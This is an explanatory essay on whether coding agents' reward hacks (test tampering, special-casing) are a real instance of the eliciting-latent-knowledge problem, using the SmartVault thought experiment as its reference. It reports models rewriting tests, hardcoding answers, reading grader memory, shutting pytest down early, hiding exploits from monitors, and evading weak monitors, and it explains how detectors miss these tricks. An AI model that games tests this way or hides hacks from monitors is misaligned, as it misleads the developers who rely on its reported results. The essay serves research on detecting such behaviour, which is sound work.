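# How test tampering by coding agents differs from the camera-tampering thought experiment in eliciting latent knowledge

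## What are the two cases, and why are they compared?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report facts that it knows but its overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make powerful AI systems act as people intend, posed the problem in December 2021 through a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. The knowledge is "latent" because it is hidden from the person asking, though it may be plain to the AI.

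Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software with little step-by-step direction. They read and edit a project's files, run the result and try again. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward over many attempts. Coding agents commonly earn a reward when a set of automatic tests passes, and some have learned to make the tests pass without doing the work. An overseer who looks only at the test results then wrongly believes the agent did the work, much as the owner of the vault sees a diamond that is no longer there.

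### How the vault works

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators (moving parts that a computer controls). The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators to protect the diamond from a skilled thief, so an AI operates them.

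The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the outcomes in forecast videos are good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then considers many possible action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast video this model rates highest, so nobody has to explain to the AI how to stop a burglar.

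The search selects action sequences by how good the video looks. A sequence that traps the thief scores the same as one that replaces the diamond with a fake or one that makes the camera show a false picture, because in all three the video ends with what looks like the diamond on its pedestal.

In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, the human evaluator sees the action sequence as well as video from before and after it. A person can follow some sequences from start to finish, but many are far too complicated for the evaluator to work out what the commands do together. In one example, an attack corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors. The conditions look harmless and no human understands the physics involved, so a person could study the commands at length and see nothing wrong. In such cases the evaluator fails because the actions are too complex, which matters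 a good deal for the comparison with code, where reviewers also receive a complete record of what the agent changed.

An owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't rely on it. It might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and they consider a world where people keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system needlessly dangerous. They focus instead on the predictor, which forecasts what the camera will show. If the camera will show a diamond because the planned actions tamper with it, the predictor can forecast that image reliably only if its calculation takes the tampering into account. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, but it outputs only video, which doesn't reveal it.

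### The reporter

Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions about what the predictor knows. The reporter shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, then produces an answer in words. If the owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and the reporter truthfully answers "no", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

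Training the reporter requires questions with correct answers, and people can supply those answers only when they can tell what happened. The natural plan is therefore to start with easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are so clumsy that any observer notices them. People label what happened and train the reporter on those labels, hoping that it will keep answering honestly when the cases become hard.

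Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator answers from the predictor's latent knowledge, while the human simulator answers with what a human would conclude from the same evidence, even if that conclusion is wrong. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difference with the diamond's location. A person thinks in terms such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the predictor may track what occupies every point in space. The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and converts its position into the person's terms. The human simulator doesn't use the points. It uses the actions and the forecast video, and answers with what a person looking at them would believe.

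The honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, because what people would believe is then also true. If the diamond stays where it is, both answer "yes". If a thief carries it out in front of the lens, or blocks the lens in some obvious way, both answer "no". Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person. Such a case cannot get into the training set with the right label, because the tampering would also fool the person who writes the labels, so the training data cannot distinguish the two reporters. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and scores better than an honest reporter would.

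Better labels only partly solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the vault and try to deceive a second person who is watching. Humans might be able to think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and the operator knows which one they exploited, while the observer happens to think of others. The operator's labels would expose a reporter that imitates this observer, but not one that imitates a more diligent observer who checks for all hundred flaws. The second reporter would match every label and still miss an attack that relies on something humans don't know.

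"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says it is not obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the direct translator. It rejects a training strategy as soon as it can describe a plausible situation in which the strategy fails, however unlikely, because the goal is a strategy that still works for systems much more capable than people. Applying this reasoning to present-day software means using a worst-case argument in a field where the ordinary case also matters.

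### How an agent gets past its tests

In programming, a test is a small piece of code that runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. Suppose someone gives an agent three tests and asks it for a program that sorts numbers from smallest to largest. The program should turn [2, 1] into [1, 2], [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], and [9, 4, 9] into [4, 9, 9]. The agent's program returns every list unchanged, so all three tests fail.

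The agent could repair the program. It could also change the tests, for instance by rewriting the expected answers so that they agree with the wrong output. Programmers review changes by reading a diff, the line-by-line record of what a change adds to and removes from a codebase. In simplified form, the diff for one of the altered tests would look like this, with a minus sign for the line that goes and a plus sign for the line that replaces it:

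```
- sorting 2, 1 should give 1, 2
+ sorting 2, 1 should give 2, 1
```

Test tampering is when a coding agent makes tests pass by changing the tests, or the software that runs them, without fixing the program. For example, the agent could delete the tests or change the script that runs them so that it always reports success.

In special-casing, the agent changes the program and leaves the tests as they were written. It adds one rule for each of the three lists in the tests, such as returning 1, 2 when the list is 2, 1. All three tests now pass, but the program still returns any other list unchanged, so 8, 5, 7 comes back as 8, 5, 7.

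Both are reward hacks, meaning behaviour that earns the reward without doing the intended task. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, describes real examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from programming and research tasks it set for OpenAI's model o3. Asked to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, o3 delivered code that searched the grading program's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already worked out, and returned it. The code also disabled the step the grader needed to time the work properly, so the routine seemed almost infinitely fast. On another task, o3 redefined what it means for two results to be equal, so every comparison came out as a match. On a third, it replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that always gave a perfect score.

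Real hacks can combine special-casing and tampering. In the graphics routine, fetching the grader's own answer is close to special-casing, because the program behaves differently when it is being tested, and disabling the timing step is tampering.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark of 154 hard programming problems that gives coding agents the chance to cheat on their tests. For each problem, the agent can read and edit four files: the problem, an unfinished solution, the test cases and a script that runs them. Gabor and colleagues count a program as "hardcoded test cases" if it contains the expected answers or reads them from the test file. They list changes to the test cases or the script separately. They treat "heuristic solutions" as a grey area. One example is a program that solves small inputs properly but prints 0 for every large one because 0 is usually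 right. They call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since it may be the best the agent could do.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, clear reward hacks were rare. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers in 0.7% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI altered a test file before testing in 0.7%. Heuristic solutions made up 20.7% of Claude Code's results. The other nine problems had faulty tests, some of which rejected valid answers, and each agent hardcoded answers on two to four of them. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the increase is consistent with results from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of coding tasks altered so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Frontier models often passed, and the stronger ones generally cheated more. METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs across one large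 collection of tasks, and in every run of one particular task elsewhere. How often agents hack evidently depends heavily on the task, so no single percentage describes the behaviour.

The hacks can be simple. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models could overwrite the function that tested their work. They learned to replace it with one that returned immediately without checking anything, printed results instead of checking them, or contained wrong tests that agreed with their own wrong solutions. Sometimes a model replaced the function even though its program was correct, which is like breaking the vault's camera while the diamond is still there. The researchers put those runs in a separate category.

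### Why both hacks belong in the comparison

Test tampering looks like the obvious counterpart of camera tampering, because in both the AI interferes with the instrument. Special-casing is more like a thief leaving a convincing fake diamond in the vault. The thief has not touched the camera, which accurately shows what is in front of it. Similarly, the three tests accurately show that the program gives the right answers for three lists. Christiano and colleagues count the fake diamond and the doctored camera as the same failure, because either one makes the vault look safe to its owner when the diamond is gone.

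The Alignment Research Center's later piece, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, states what the two cases have in common. It starts from the normal reason a diamond appears on camera, which is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but has a different cause. In any new case, the question is whether the diamond appears for the normal reason or for some other one. The same question applies to software with little change. The three tests normally pass because the program sorts lists. If an agent rewrites the expected answers, they pass for a different reason, and if it writes the three lists into the program, they pass for yet another.

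### The argument that coding hacks are a case of ELK

A coding hack is an instance of ELK only if the AI knows something that its overseers cannot find out, so a shared pattern of deception is not enough. The researcher Matt MacDermott has argued that reward hacking in coding often meets this condition, and that it is an everyday version of the problem the vault was meant to illustrate.

He starts with training. If developers reward an agent only for passing the tests, training strengthens every reward hack that gets through, so they want to recognise hacks before rewarding them. They can use a monitor, a model or program that inspects the agent's output, and perhaps its written reasoning, for reward hacks. But monitors make mistakes, and if developers penalise the agent whenever the monitor flags a hack, they may teach it the hacks that the monitor misses.

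In the experiments of *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a monitor read the models' written reasoning, and its worst failures were missed hacks rather than false alarms. *hacktrace* (2026) describes training against a monitor as a feedback loop, in which the training changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. METR gives the same warning and points to experiments in which strong training pressure led models to evade the monitor instead of giving up the hacks, though it would like to see more such experiments. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and then closing them, without punishing the model.

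MacDermott draws a different lesson, which is to aim at an easier target. The model that wrote the code probably knows whether it contains a hack, even where the monitor cannot tell. Developers may never have a detector that finds every hack, but they might find all the hacks that the model itself knows about. That should be easier, because the information is already somewhere in the model. It also covers the cases that matter most to him, since he considers it more worrying to reward deliberate misbehaviour than to reward an honest mistake. What remains is to find out what the model believes about its own code, and that is the problem of the vault. (He has a second argument, about a monitor that learns to predict test results.)

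Coding agents raise the same difficulty as the camera thought experiment. Suppose developers train a model to answer the question "Does this code contain a reward hack?", using code that expert reviewers have labelled. The model can do well either by answering from its own knowledge or by predicting the reviewers' verdict. Both methods give the same answer whenever the reviewers judged the code correctly, but they give different answers on hacks that would have fooled the reviewers.

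Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which analyzes ELK mathematically. In their example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to tell correct code from incorrect code, and is then given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. They represent such situations as causal diagrams, which show what affects what and what each party can observe, and prove two results about an evaluator who rewards answers according to their own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally under that reward in both familiar and new conditions reproduces the evaluator's opinion. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that reproduces the evaluator's opinion instead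 of an honest one, as long as the training method has no preference among agents that perform equally well.

The second result is the one that bears on MacDermott's argument, because it covers developers who are careful enough to label only what they can verify. It is weaker than the paper's title may suggest. It shows that success cannot be guaranteed, but does not estimate how often the failure would occur. It also applies to training based only on what the agent does, not to methods that examine the inside of the model. Finally, the model in the example judges code it is shown, whereas MacDermott is interested in a model that wrote the code and may, in some sense, remember why it wrote it that way.

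The weakest step in MacDermott's argument, as he acknowledges, is the claim that the model knows it is reward hacking. He thinks models usually do know, and METR's results offer some support. When METR asked o3 whether one of its hacking plans followed the user's intention, o3 answered no every time. But MacDermott is less confident about hacks that fool a monitor, because the model may usually be as unaware of those hacks as the monitor is.

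The vault story is set up so that the AI knows about the tampering, because its predictor could not forecast the false picture without taking the tampering into account. There is no such guarantee for code in general. An agent that writes the three test lists into a sorting program almost certainly knows what it has done, but a person would spot that hack by reading the three extra lines. A program that prints 0 for every large input is harder to judge, and the agent that wrote it may well consider it a reasonable solution. So the hacks an agent most certainly knows about may mostly be ones that people can catch without its help. If so, coding would provide few examples of ELK in the strict sense, where the model knows the decisive fact and even reviewers with good tools cannot establish it with reasonable effort.

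The two cases correspond least closely at the predictor, because a coding agent is a policy (a model trained to choose actions directly) and need not contain a separate part that predicts the test results.

| | Camera case | Coding case |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | The diamond, safe in the vault | A program that works |
| What they check | The camera | The tests |
| Interference with the check | Tampering with the camera | Test tampering |
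| A counterfeit that passes the check | A fake diamond | Special-casing |
| Record of what the AI did | The action sequence | The diff |
| What chooses the actions | A search through the predictor's forecasts | The policy itself |
| What holds the hidden fact | The predictor | No clear counterpart; perhaps the policy, if it knows |
| What answers questions about it | The reporter | No separate part; people can only question the agent or train a model to answer |

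## Can a person who reads the diff see today's coding hacks?

When an agent rewrites a test or writes the expected answers into its program, the evidence is in the diff. A programmer who opens the diff for the sorting task can see at once that something is wrong, because a line in the test now gives 2, 1 as the correct output of a program meant to sort numbers. The vault's owner sees only a video of the diamond on its pedestal, and can't detect the tampering by studying the video more closely.

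The most obvious objection to treating coding hacks as a case of ELK is that a person can often see them in the diff. The objection is strong, because people designed programming languages so that other people could read them. A reviewer can often catch test tampering without understanding the program. An agent repairing a sorting program has little reason to change the expected answers, so any change to them calls for an explanation. Special-casing takes a little more reading, but a program that contains the exact lists from the tests, each with its answer beside it, looks nothing like a method for sorting.

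Real hacks can be just as obvious. *ImpossibleBench*, the set of tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, includes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 faced a test that wrongly required two identical things to be different. Despite instructions not to modify the tests, the agent removed the word "not" from the test and added a comment explaining why the test had been mistaken. In another run, a test required one value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 created a new kind of value that counts as equal to any text. A reviewer could recognize this hack without questioning the agent, because its comment reads "Compare equal to any string to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality."

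### The vault's evaluator has a record too

A complete record of the AI's actions doesn't make the vault safe, because the evaluator imagined by Christiano and colleagues has that record and still can't follow the complicated action sequences. A code reviewer can also see what the AI did, but understands more of it.

To understand a hack, a reviewer has to connect a changed line with its effect on the check. This is easy when an agent removes "not" from a test, because the line is part of the check. In the attack on the vault computer's memory, the connection depends on physics that no human knows. Code changes can fall anywhere between these two cases. For example, an agent could change a setting in one file that stops some tests in another file from running. A reviewer could read each line, but would need to know how the project fits together to see what the change did.

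Most of the hacks described so far are fairly easy to see in the diff. They resemble the easy cases on which Christiano and colleagues would train the reporter, where a weak AI runs the vault. This limits what researchers can learn about ELK from them, because a model that truthfully reports every one could be either a direct translator or a human simulator.

The comparison with a weak AI is not quite right, because today's agents are capable programmers, and a crude hack doesn't show that the agent couldn't have written a subtler one. An agent that only needs three tests to pass gains nothing by disguising its hack, because the tests only compare outputs. Hacks might therefore become harder to see once developers start to reward agents for code that looks right to a reader, even if the agents' skills stay the same.

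### Short programs

The best support for the visibility argument comes from EvilGenie, the benchmark built by Gabor and colleagues, in which an agent writes one short file to solve a contest problem. Gabor and colleagues looked for hacks in three ways:

- They withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. They flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one of these held-out tests.
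- They flagged any edit to the test files, and any deletion of them.
- They gave language models the problem statement and the agent's final program, and asked whether the program was a hack, a heuristic solution or a legitimate attempt.

When any of these methods flagged a run by one of the three commercial agents, a person reviewed it and made the final decision.

The model judges didn't see the test cases, so they were much like a person who reads only the finished code. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every hack that Gabor and colleagues knew about and raised one false alarm, over a legitimate program that contained an adjustable number. GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes on these problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 missed four cases.

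These results come from 308 programs by Codex and Claude Code, only 12 of which contained hacks. Judging by the agents' hack rates, only about four of those 12 came from problems with sound tests. A competent reader can apparently recognise plain hardcoding in a short program, but the sample is too small to estimate how often such a reader would fail.

The held-out tests were less accurate than the judges. Across the three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test and failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts were too slow, and one overlooked an unusual input. The held-out tests also missed three heuristic programs by Claude Code because the problem's tests covered too little. No hardcoded program passed all the held-out tests on a sound problem, so Gabor and colleagues think the tests could serve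 as a first filter that takes little compute. The tests added very little once a model had read the code.

Watching for edits to the test files had a different weakness, which was that it could flag correct programs. In several runs, Gemini CLI wrote a correct program, passed the tests, and then deleted the testing script. Gabor and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to clean up its own test files. A person reading the diff can see that the script is gone, but can't tell from the deletion alone whether the program works.

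### Whole projects

Contest programs are short, and Gabor and colleagues expect hacks to be harder to detect in larger codebases. *ImpossibleBench* tests this, and its design also lets the researchers know that a run contains a hack even if nobody can spot it.

The researchers start with an ordinary coding task and alter its tests so that they contradict the written description. Sometimes they change a single expected answer, so that a program meant to recognise prime numbers must return false for 7. Sometimes they keep the original test and add another that contradicts it, so that no honest program could pass both. They tell the agent not to modify the tests, and to follow the description if it conflicts with them. An agent that obeys will fail, so if an agent passes, either its program departs from the description or it has interfered with the tests. For the larger tasks, the researchers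 also run the original, correct solution against the altered tests and discard any tests it passes.

The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems that EvilGenie also uses, and SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from real open-source projects with many files. GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the contest problems that had one altered answer, and on 76% of the project tasks altered in the same way.

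The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors on 193 transcripts of successful cheating on the short problems and 2,371 on the projects. *ImpossibleBench* reports that the monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems. On the projects, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Both models are from 2025. Newer monitors may well do better, but newer agents may also produce hacks that are harder to catch. The drop between short problems and projects is more informative than the exact percentages, because the researchers gave the monitors the same instructions for both.

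One hack that got past Opus 4 involved Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The task was to stop Django from relying on an old name for a database setting, "db", and use the newer name "database" instead. The altered test required the old name to take priority when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote a correct version, which failed the test, and then reversed the order. In simplified form, it made this change to its own first attempt:

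```
- use "database"; if it is missing, use "db"
+ use "db"; if it is missing, use "database"
```

The agent described this as "backward compatibility" (keeping older set-ups working), and the monitor accepted the explanation. Any programmer could read the final line, but to see the problem, a reviewer would have to compare it with the task and notice that the order is the wrong way round, even though the agent gave a plausible reason for it. Even the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had invented the reason to justify the hack or had misunderstood the task.

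Some of the misses may reflect disagreement about what is acceptable. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the hacks in *ImpossibleBench* correct a test that really is wrong. This breaks the agent's instructions, but the project's owner might welcome it. The misses may therefore include changes that the monitor identified but classified as acceptable, as well as hacks it failed to identify.

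### What human reviewers catch

These figures are all for models reading code. Few studies have measured how often people catch hacks. Most studies that involve people treat their judgments as correct and score a model against them, so they can't be used to find the people's mistakes.

This problem affects the study that seems closest to the question. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) used Claude to generate conversations between a user and a coding agent, some with hacks and some without. Three software engineers then labelled them independently. They agreed fairly well on which conversations contained a hack, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rated the hacks moderately hard to detect, averaging about 2.5 out of 5. Deshpande and colleagues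 conclude that people do well at this task, while the tested models struggled, especially with hacks that depend on what the code means in context.

The selection of examples makes the result for people hard to interpret. The engineers rejected about a fifth of the generated records, and Deshpande and colleagues removed these from the benchmark. If the engineers failed to recognise a hack, they probably rejected its record, so the benchmark may contain mostly hacks that people can see.

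GPT-5.2 had a "detection rate" of 63% when it could compare several records side by side and 45% when it judged each record alone. This rate is an F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed hacks, so it doesn't mean that the model found 63% of the hacks. The improvement from comparing records may matter in practice, because someone reviewing an agent's change usually sees only one attempt.

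For *hacktrace*, a person who was not one of the authors labelled 305 runs without seeing a model judge's labels, but with another model's help in reading the code. The person and the judge chose the same category in 78.5% of cases and mostly disagreed over neighbouring categories, such as hardcoding and special-casing. Where the agent could not edit the tests, the person confirmed all 40 hardcoding cases in the sample.

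*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) compares a model judge with two of the paper's authors on 400 runs of repair tasks in software projects. The judge and the human annotators agreed on whether the agent had attempted an exploit in 87.8% of runs and on whether the exploit had worked in 82.3%. In one of the four settings, agreement on success fell to 70%, mainly because the judge marked exploits as successful when the annotators didn't. These figures don't establish which of them was right. *ImpossibleBench* could settle such disagreements, since a pass proves that the agent cheated, but it reports detection rates only for models.

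Research on everyday code review doesn't show whether reviewers would notice these hacks either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) measures people's activity when they review AI-written changes in public software projects, including how many of their comments evaluate the code. It doesn't measure whether they find what is wrong.

The most useful experiment on people, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), studied ordinary defects. It gave 36 participants programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code in some tasks, code with a defect that made the available checks fail in others, and code with a silent defect that passed the checks in the rest. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some made only generic checks or never produced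 the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it.

Silent defects differ from reward hacks, and a program full of copied test answers may be easier to notice than a subtle mistake. But a successful hack also makes the checks pass, which removes the warning that prompted these participants to look more closely. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said they rarely go through an agent's work unless it isn't working. The visibility argument assumes that the programmer looks. Finding enough time to read all the code is a separate problem, but even people who have the time may not look carefully when everything appears to be in order.

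A reviewer can also notice a defect and still accept the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on software changes that looked plausible but were wrong. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had described the defect. It may have treated the behaviour in question as outside the task's requirements, although the researchers did not check this explanation. These reviewers were models, and people may behave differently, but the result shows that a reviewer can see the relevant fact and draw the wrong conclusion from it, as the monitor did with the Django change.

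### Code that reviewers can read but not classify

Some programs are easy to read, but it is hard to tell whether they are hacks. One program that Claude wrote for EvilGenie calculated the right answer, but also contained a list of long decimal numbers taken from the test cases, with an instruction to print each one in a particular form. It used the list only because the tests arbitrarily demanded a different number of decimal places each time. The list looks like textbook special-casing, and GPT-5 flagged the program as a hack, but Gabor and colleagues decided that it wasn't one.

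GPT-5 made the opposite mistake on a problem with an incorrect test case, where it missed two hacks. This is possibly because a judge that hasn't seen the faulty test can mistake a program written to pass it for one with an unintentional bug. So to recognise special-casing, a reader sometimes needs the problem description and the tests as well as the program's diff.

In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs overall. Their agreement fell to 86.4% on one family of tasks because they had different thresholds for what counted as noise. Each judge matched the human verdict in 19 of 25 cases that people had labelled clearly. The researchers chose these cases partly to examine disagreements, so the figure probably understates the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs.

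Such cases weaken the claim that anyone can recognise a hack on sight, but they don't make coding more like the vault. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with a clear answer, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and set borderline cases aside. Two well-informed reviewers can disagree about whether a heuristic is acceptable because they define a hack differently, even if they know everything the agent knows.

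### What the diff leaves out

A diff contains less than the vault's action sequence, which this comparison has so far treated as its counterpart. The vault's evaluator can see every command that the vault carries out. A code reviewer sees only how the files differ before and after the agent's work, so the reviewer misses anything the agent did and then undid, and anything it only looked at. For example, the reviewer of the Django change would never see the correct version that the agent wrote first.

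Some hacks take place entirely outside the diff. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions on one task to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent that gets the answer this way can then submit a program that looks normal. A reviewer would discover the hack only by reading the log of the agent's commands, or if the agent admitted it.

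*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 study of how developers reward coding agents, describes a similar shortcut in tasks taken from real projects. The original repair is often available online, so an agent can find and copy it. The study treats this as a reward hack because the agent is supposed to work out the repair itself. But the copied code may be correct, in which case the diamond is still in the vault and the developers are wrong only about how it stayed there. This matters much more to someone measuring the agent's ability or deciding what to reward than to someone who just wants the software to work.

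Other hacks appear in the diff but are split up or look like legitimate code. Programmers sometimes have good reasons to skip a test, for example when it cannot run on a particular system. *The Verification Horizon* warns that an agent's changes to the testing machinery can resemble these legitimate adjustments while altering which tests run. *ImpossibleBench* found programs that counted how many times a test had called them and returned a different result on a later call. Counters are common in programs, so if an agent put the counter in one file and the code that used it in another, neither would look suspicious alone.

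*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that in automated research, where agents run experiments and a program scores the results, hacks are often programs with several steps. A reviewer can't rely on finding one incriminating line and must work out what the steps achieve together, which is also the difficulty with the vault's longer action sequences. The steps of a hack may still be much easier to understand than an attack based on unknown physics.

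Giving the reviewer the complete log restores the missing information but adds more to read. As with action sequences, a reviewer can have access to everything and still not understand what happened. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model judges with human annotators on 200 sampled runs. The models agreed closely with the annotators on narrow matters, such as which files the agent had read, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, because that required tracking its actions from start to finish through long logs.

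### Hacks that nobody found

Any collection of known hacks makes hacks look easy to see, because someone had to notice each one for it to be included. The examples used to argue that reviewers can see hacks are therefore a biased sample. If agents also produced hacks that no reviewer could recognise, most studies would count them as legitimate successes.

Gabor and colleagues reviewed the programs that their methods flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so their hack rates are lower bounds. They think it unlikely that many illegitimate programs could pass both the visible and held-out tests and also go undetected by the model judges. That seems reasonable for short contest problems, where there is little code to hide a hack in, but less so for a large project.

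One estimate of what a search missed comes from MALT (METR, 2025), a dataset of agent runs sorted by whether they show behaviour such as cheating or giving up early. METR presumed 8,229 of the runs to be benign because it had neither detected nor induced any such behaviour in them, but nobody had reviewed them by hand. Based on a set that people had reviewed, METR expected about 6% of these labels to be wrong, or roughly 490 runs. Not all of these would be reward hacks, since MALT covers other behaviour too. They also weren't necessarily hard to see, since a person could presumably recognise many of them after opening the file.

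*ImpossibleBench* largely avoids the bias, because any pass must be a hack, whether or not anyone can recognise it. Its low detection rates on whole projects are worrying, and they should therefore carry more weight than a reassuringly low count of hacks elsewhere. But the researchers made the tasks impossible to pass honestly, so the hacks may differ from those that agents produce when an honest solution exists.

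METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on detection. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news article about the evaluation, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a whole day. METR counted as cheating any run in which the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had previously evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate changed enormously with the way METR treated those runs:

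| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the standard estimate of 11.3 hours assumes that METR found all the cheating. Any cheating it missed counted as success, which would make the estimate too high by an unknown amount.

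METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents from its own use of the model, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection, which can happen when developers train a model against an imperfect monitor.

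A falling hack rate is therefore hard to interpret. On EvilGenie, Anthropic's newer reasoning models hacked less often than its older ones. This could be a real improvement, but Gabor and colleagues tested all the models on the same problems, and stronger models can solve more of them honestly. They cannot rule out that the newer models still hack on harder tasks, where a reader would also be less likely to notice it, if the results from whole projects are a guide.

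## Do reruns and held-out tests settle what the camera could not?

Besides reading a program, a developer can check it by copying it to a clean machine, running it on inputs the agent never saw, and scoring the results with software the agent never touched. If the first run leaves doubts, the developer can reset everything and try again.

The owner of the vault can't do this, because a plan plays out only once and the owner learns the result only through sensors. Looking in person doesn't help, because Christiano and colleagues treat a human visitor as another sensor. In the case that worries them most, the vault's AI, probably acting with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitors and writes their report for them. A sorting program can't stop a developer from running it on another list.

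### Putting the original tests back

The simplest check is for the developer to replace the agent's copy of the tests with the original files and run them again. This undoes test tampering even if nobody has noticed it. If the agent changed a test so that 2, 1 counted as the right output for a sorting program, the program will fail the restored test. The check doesn't catch special-casing, because a special-cased program still gives the right answers for the three original lists.

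Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured what this protection achieves. Their agents tried to improve machine-learning models for three tasks, and the script that calculated each model's score was among the files that the agents could edit. Atinafu and Cohen compared the score that this script reported with one they calculated from an untouched copy of the code. They also logged any attempt to read the test data during training, which would let a model learn the answers in advance. They first ran scripted attacks that tried both tricks, with 240 runs for each level of protection:

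| Protection | Tampering with the score | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Score calculated from an untouched copy | Never succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Test data blocked during training | Always succeeded | Never succeeded |
| Both | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

Agents working without a script tried to tamper with the evaluation in about half of the runs, and the logs showed no attempt to read the test data. Calculating the score from untouched code reduced successful tampering to zero. The design nearly guaranteed that result, since the score no longer came from a file the agent could change. Protecting the score also added roughly 25% to 31% to the median running time, which is a more informative finding.

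The high rate of attempts is weak evidence about current agents, because both language models were small and old, and Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever the reason for it. They were more careful about mismatches between reported and recalculated scores, which they labelled inconclusive without other evidence. They did so because the scores also disagreed in control runs where the agent changed nothing, in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other.

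### A leaky evaluator and a strict one

Restoring the test files doesn't help if a program can interfere with the tests while they run. Pytest, a common testing tool for Python, runs the submitted code and also loads files that come with it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied three hacks that exploit this:

- The program shuts pytest down with a signal that means success, before pytest can record a failure.
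- The program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, much like the one GPT-5 created in *ImpossibleBench*.
- The submission includes a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed.

Hu and colleagues call the ordinary pytest set-up "leaky". Their strict evaluator runs the program in a separate process, calls the relevant function on the same test inputs, and compares the text of each result with the expected answer. A program that quits early returns nothing and fails. The object that equals everything can't affect a text comparison, and the configuration file never loads because the evaluator doesn't use pytest.

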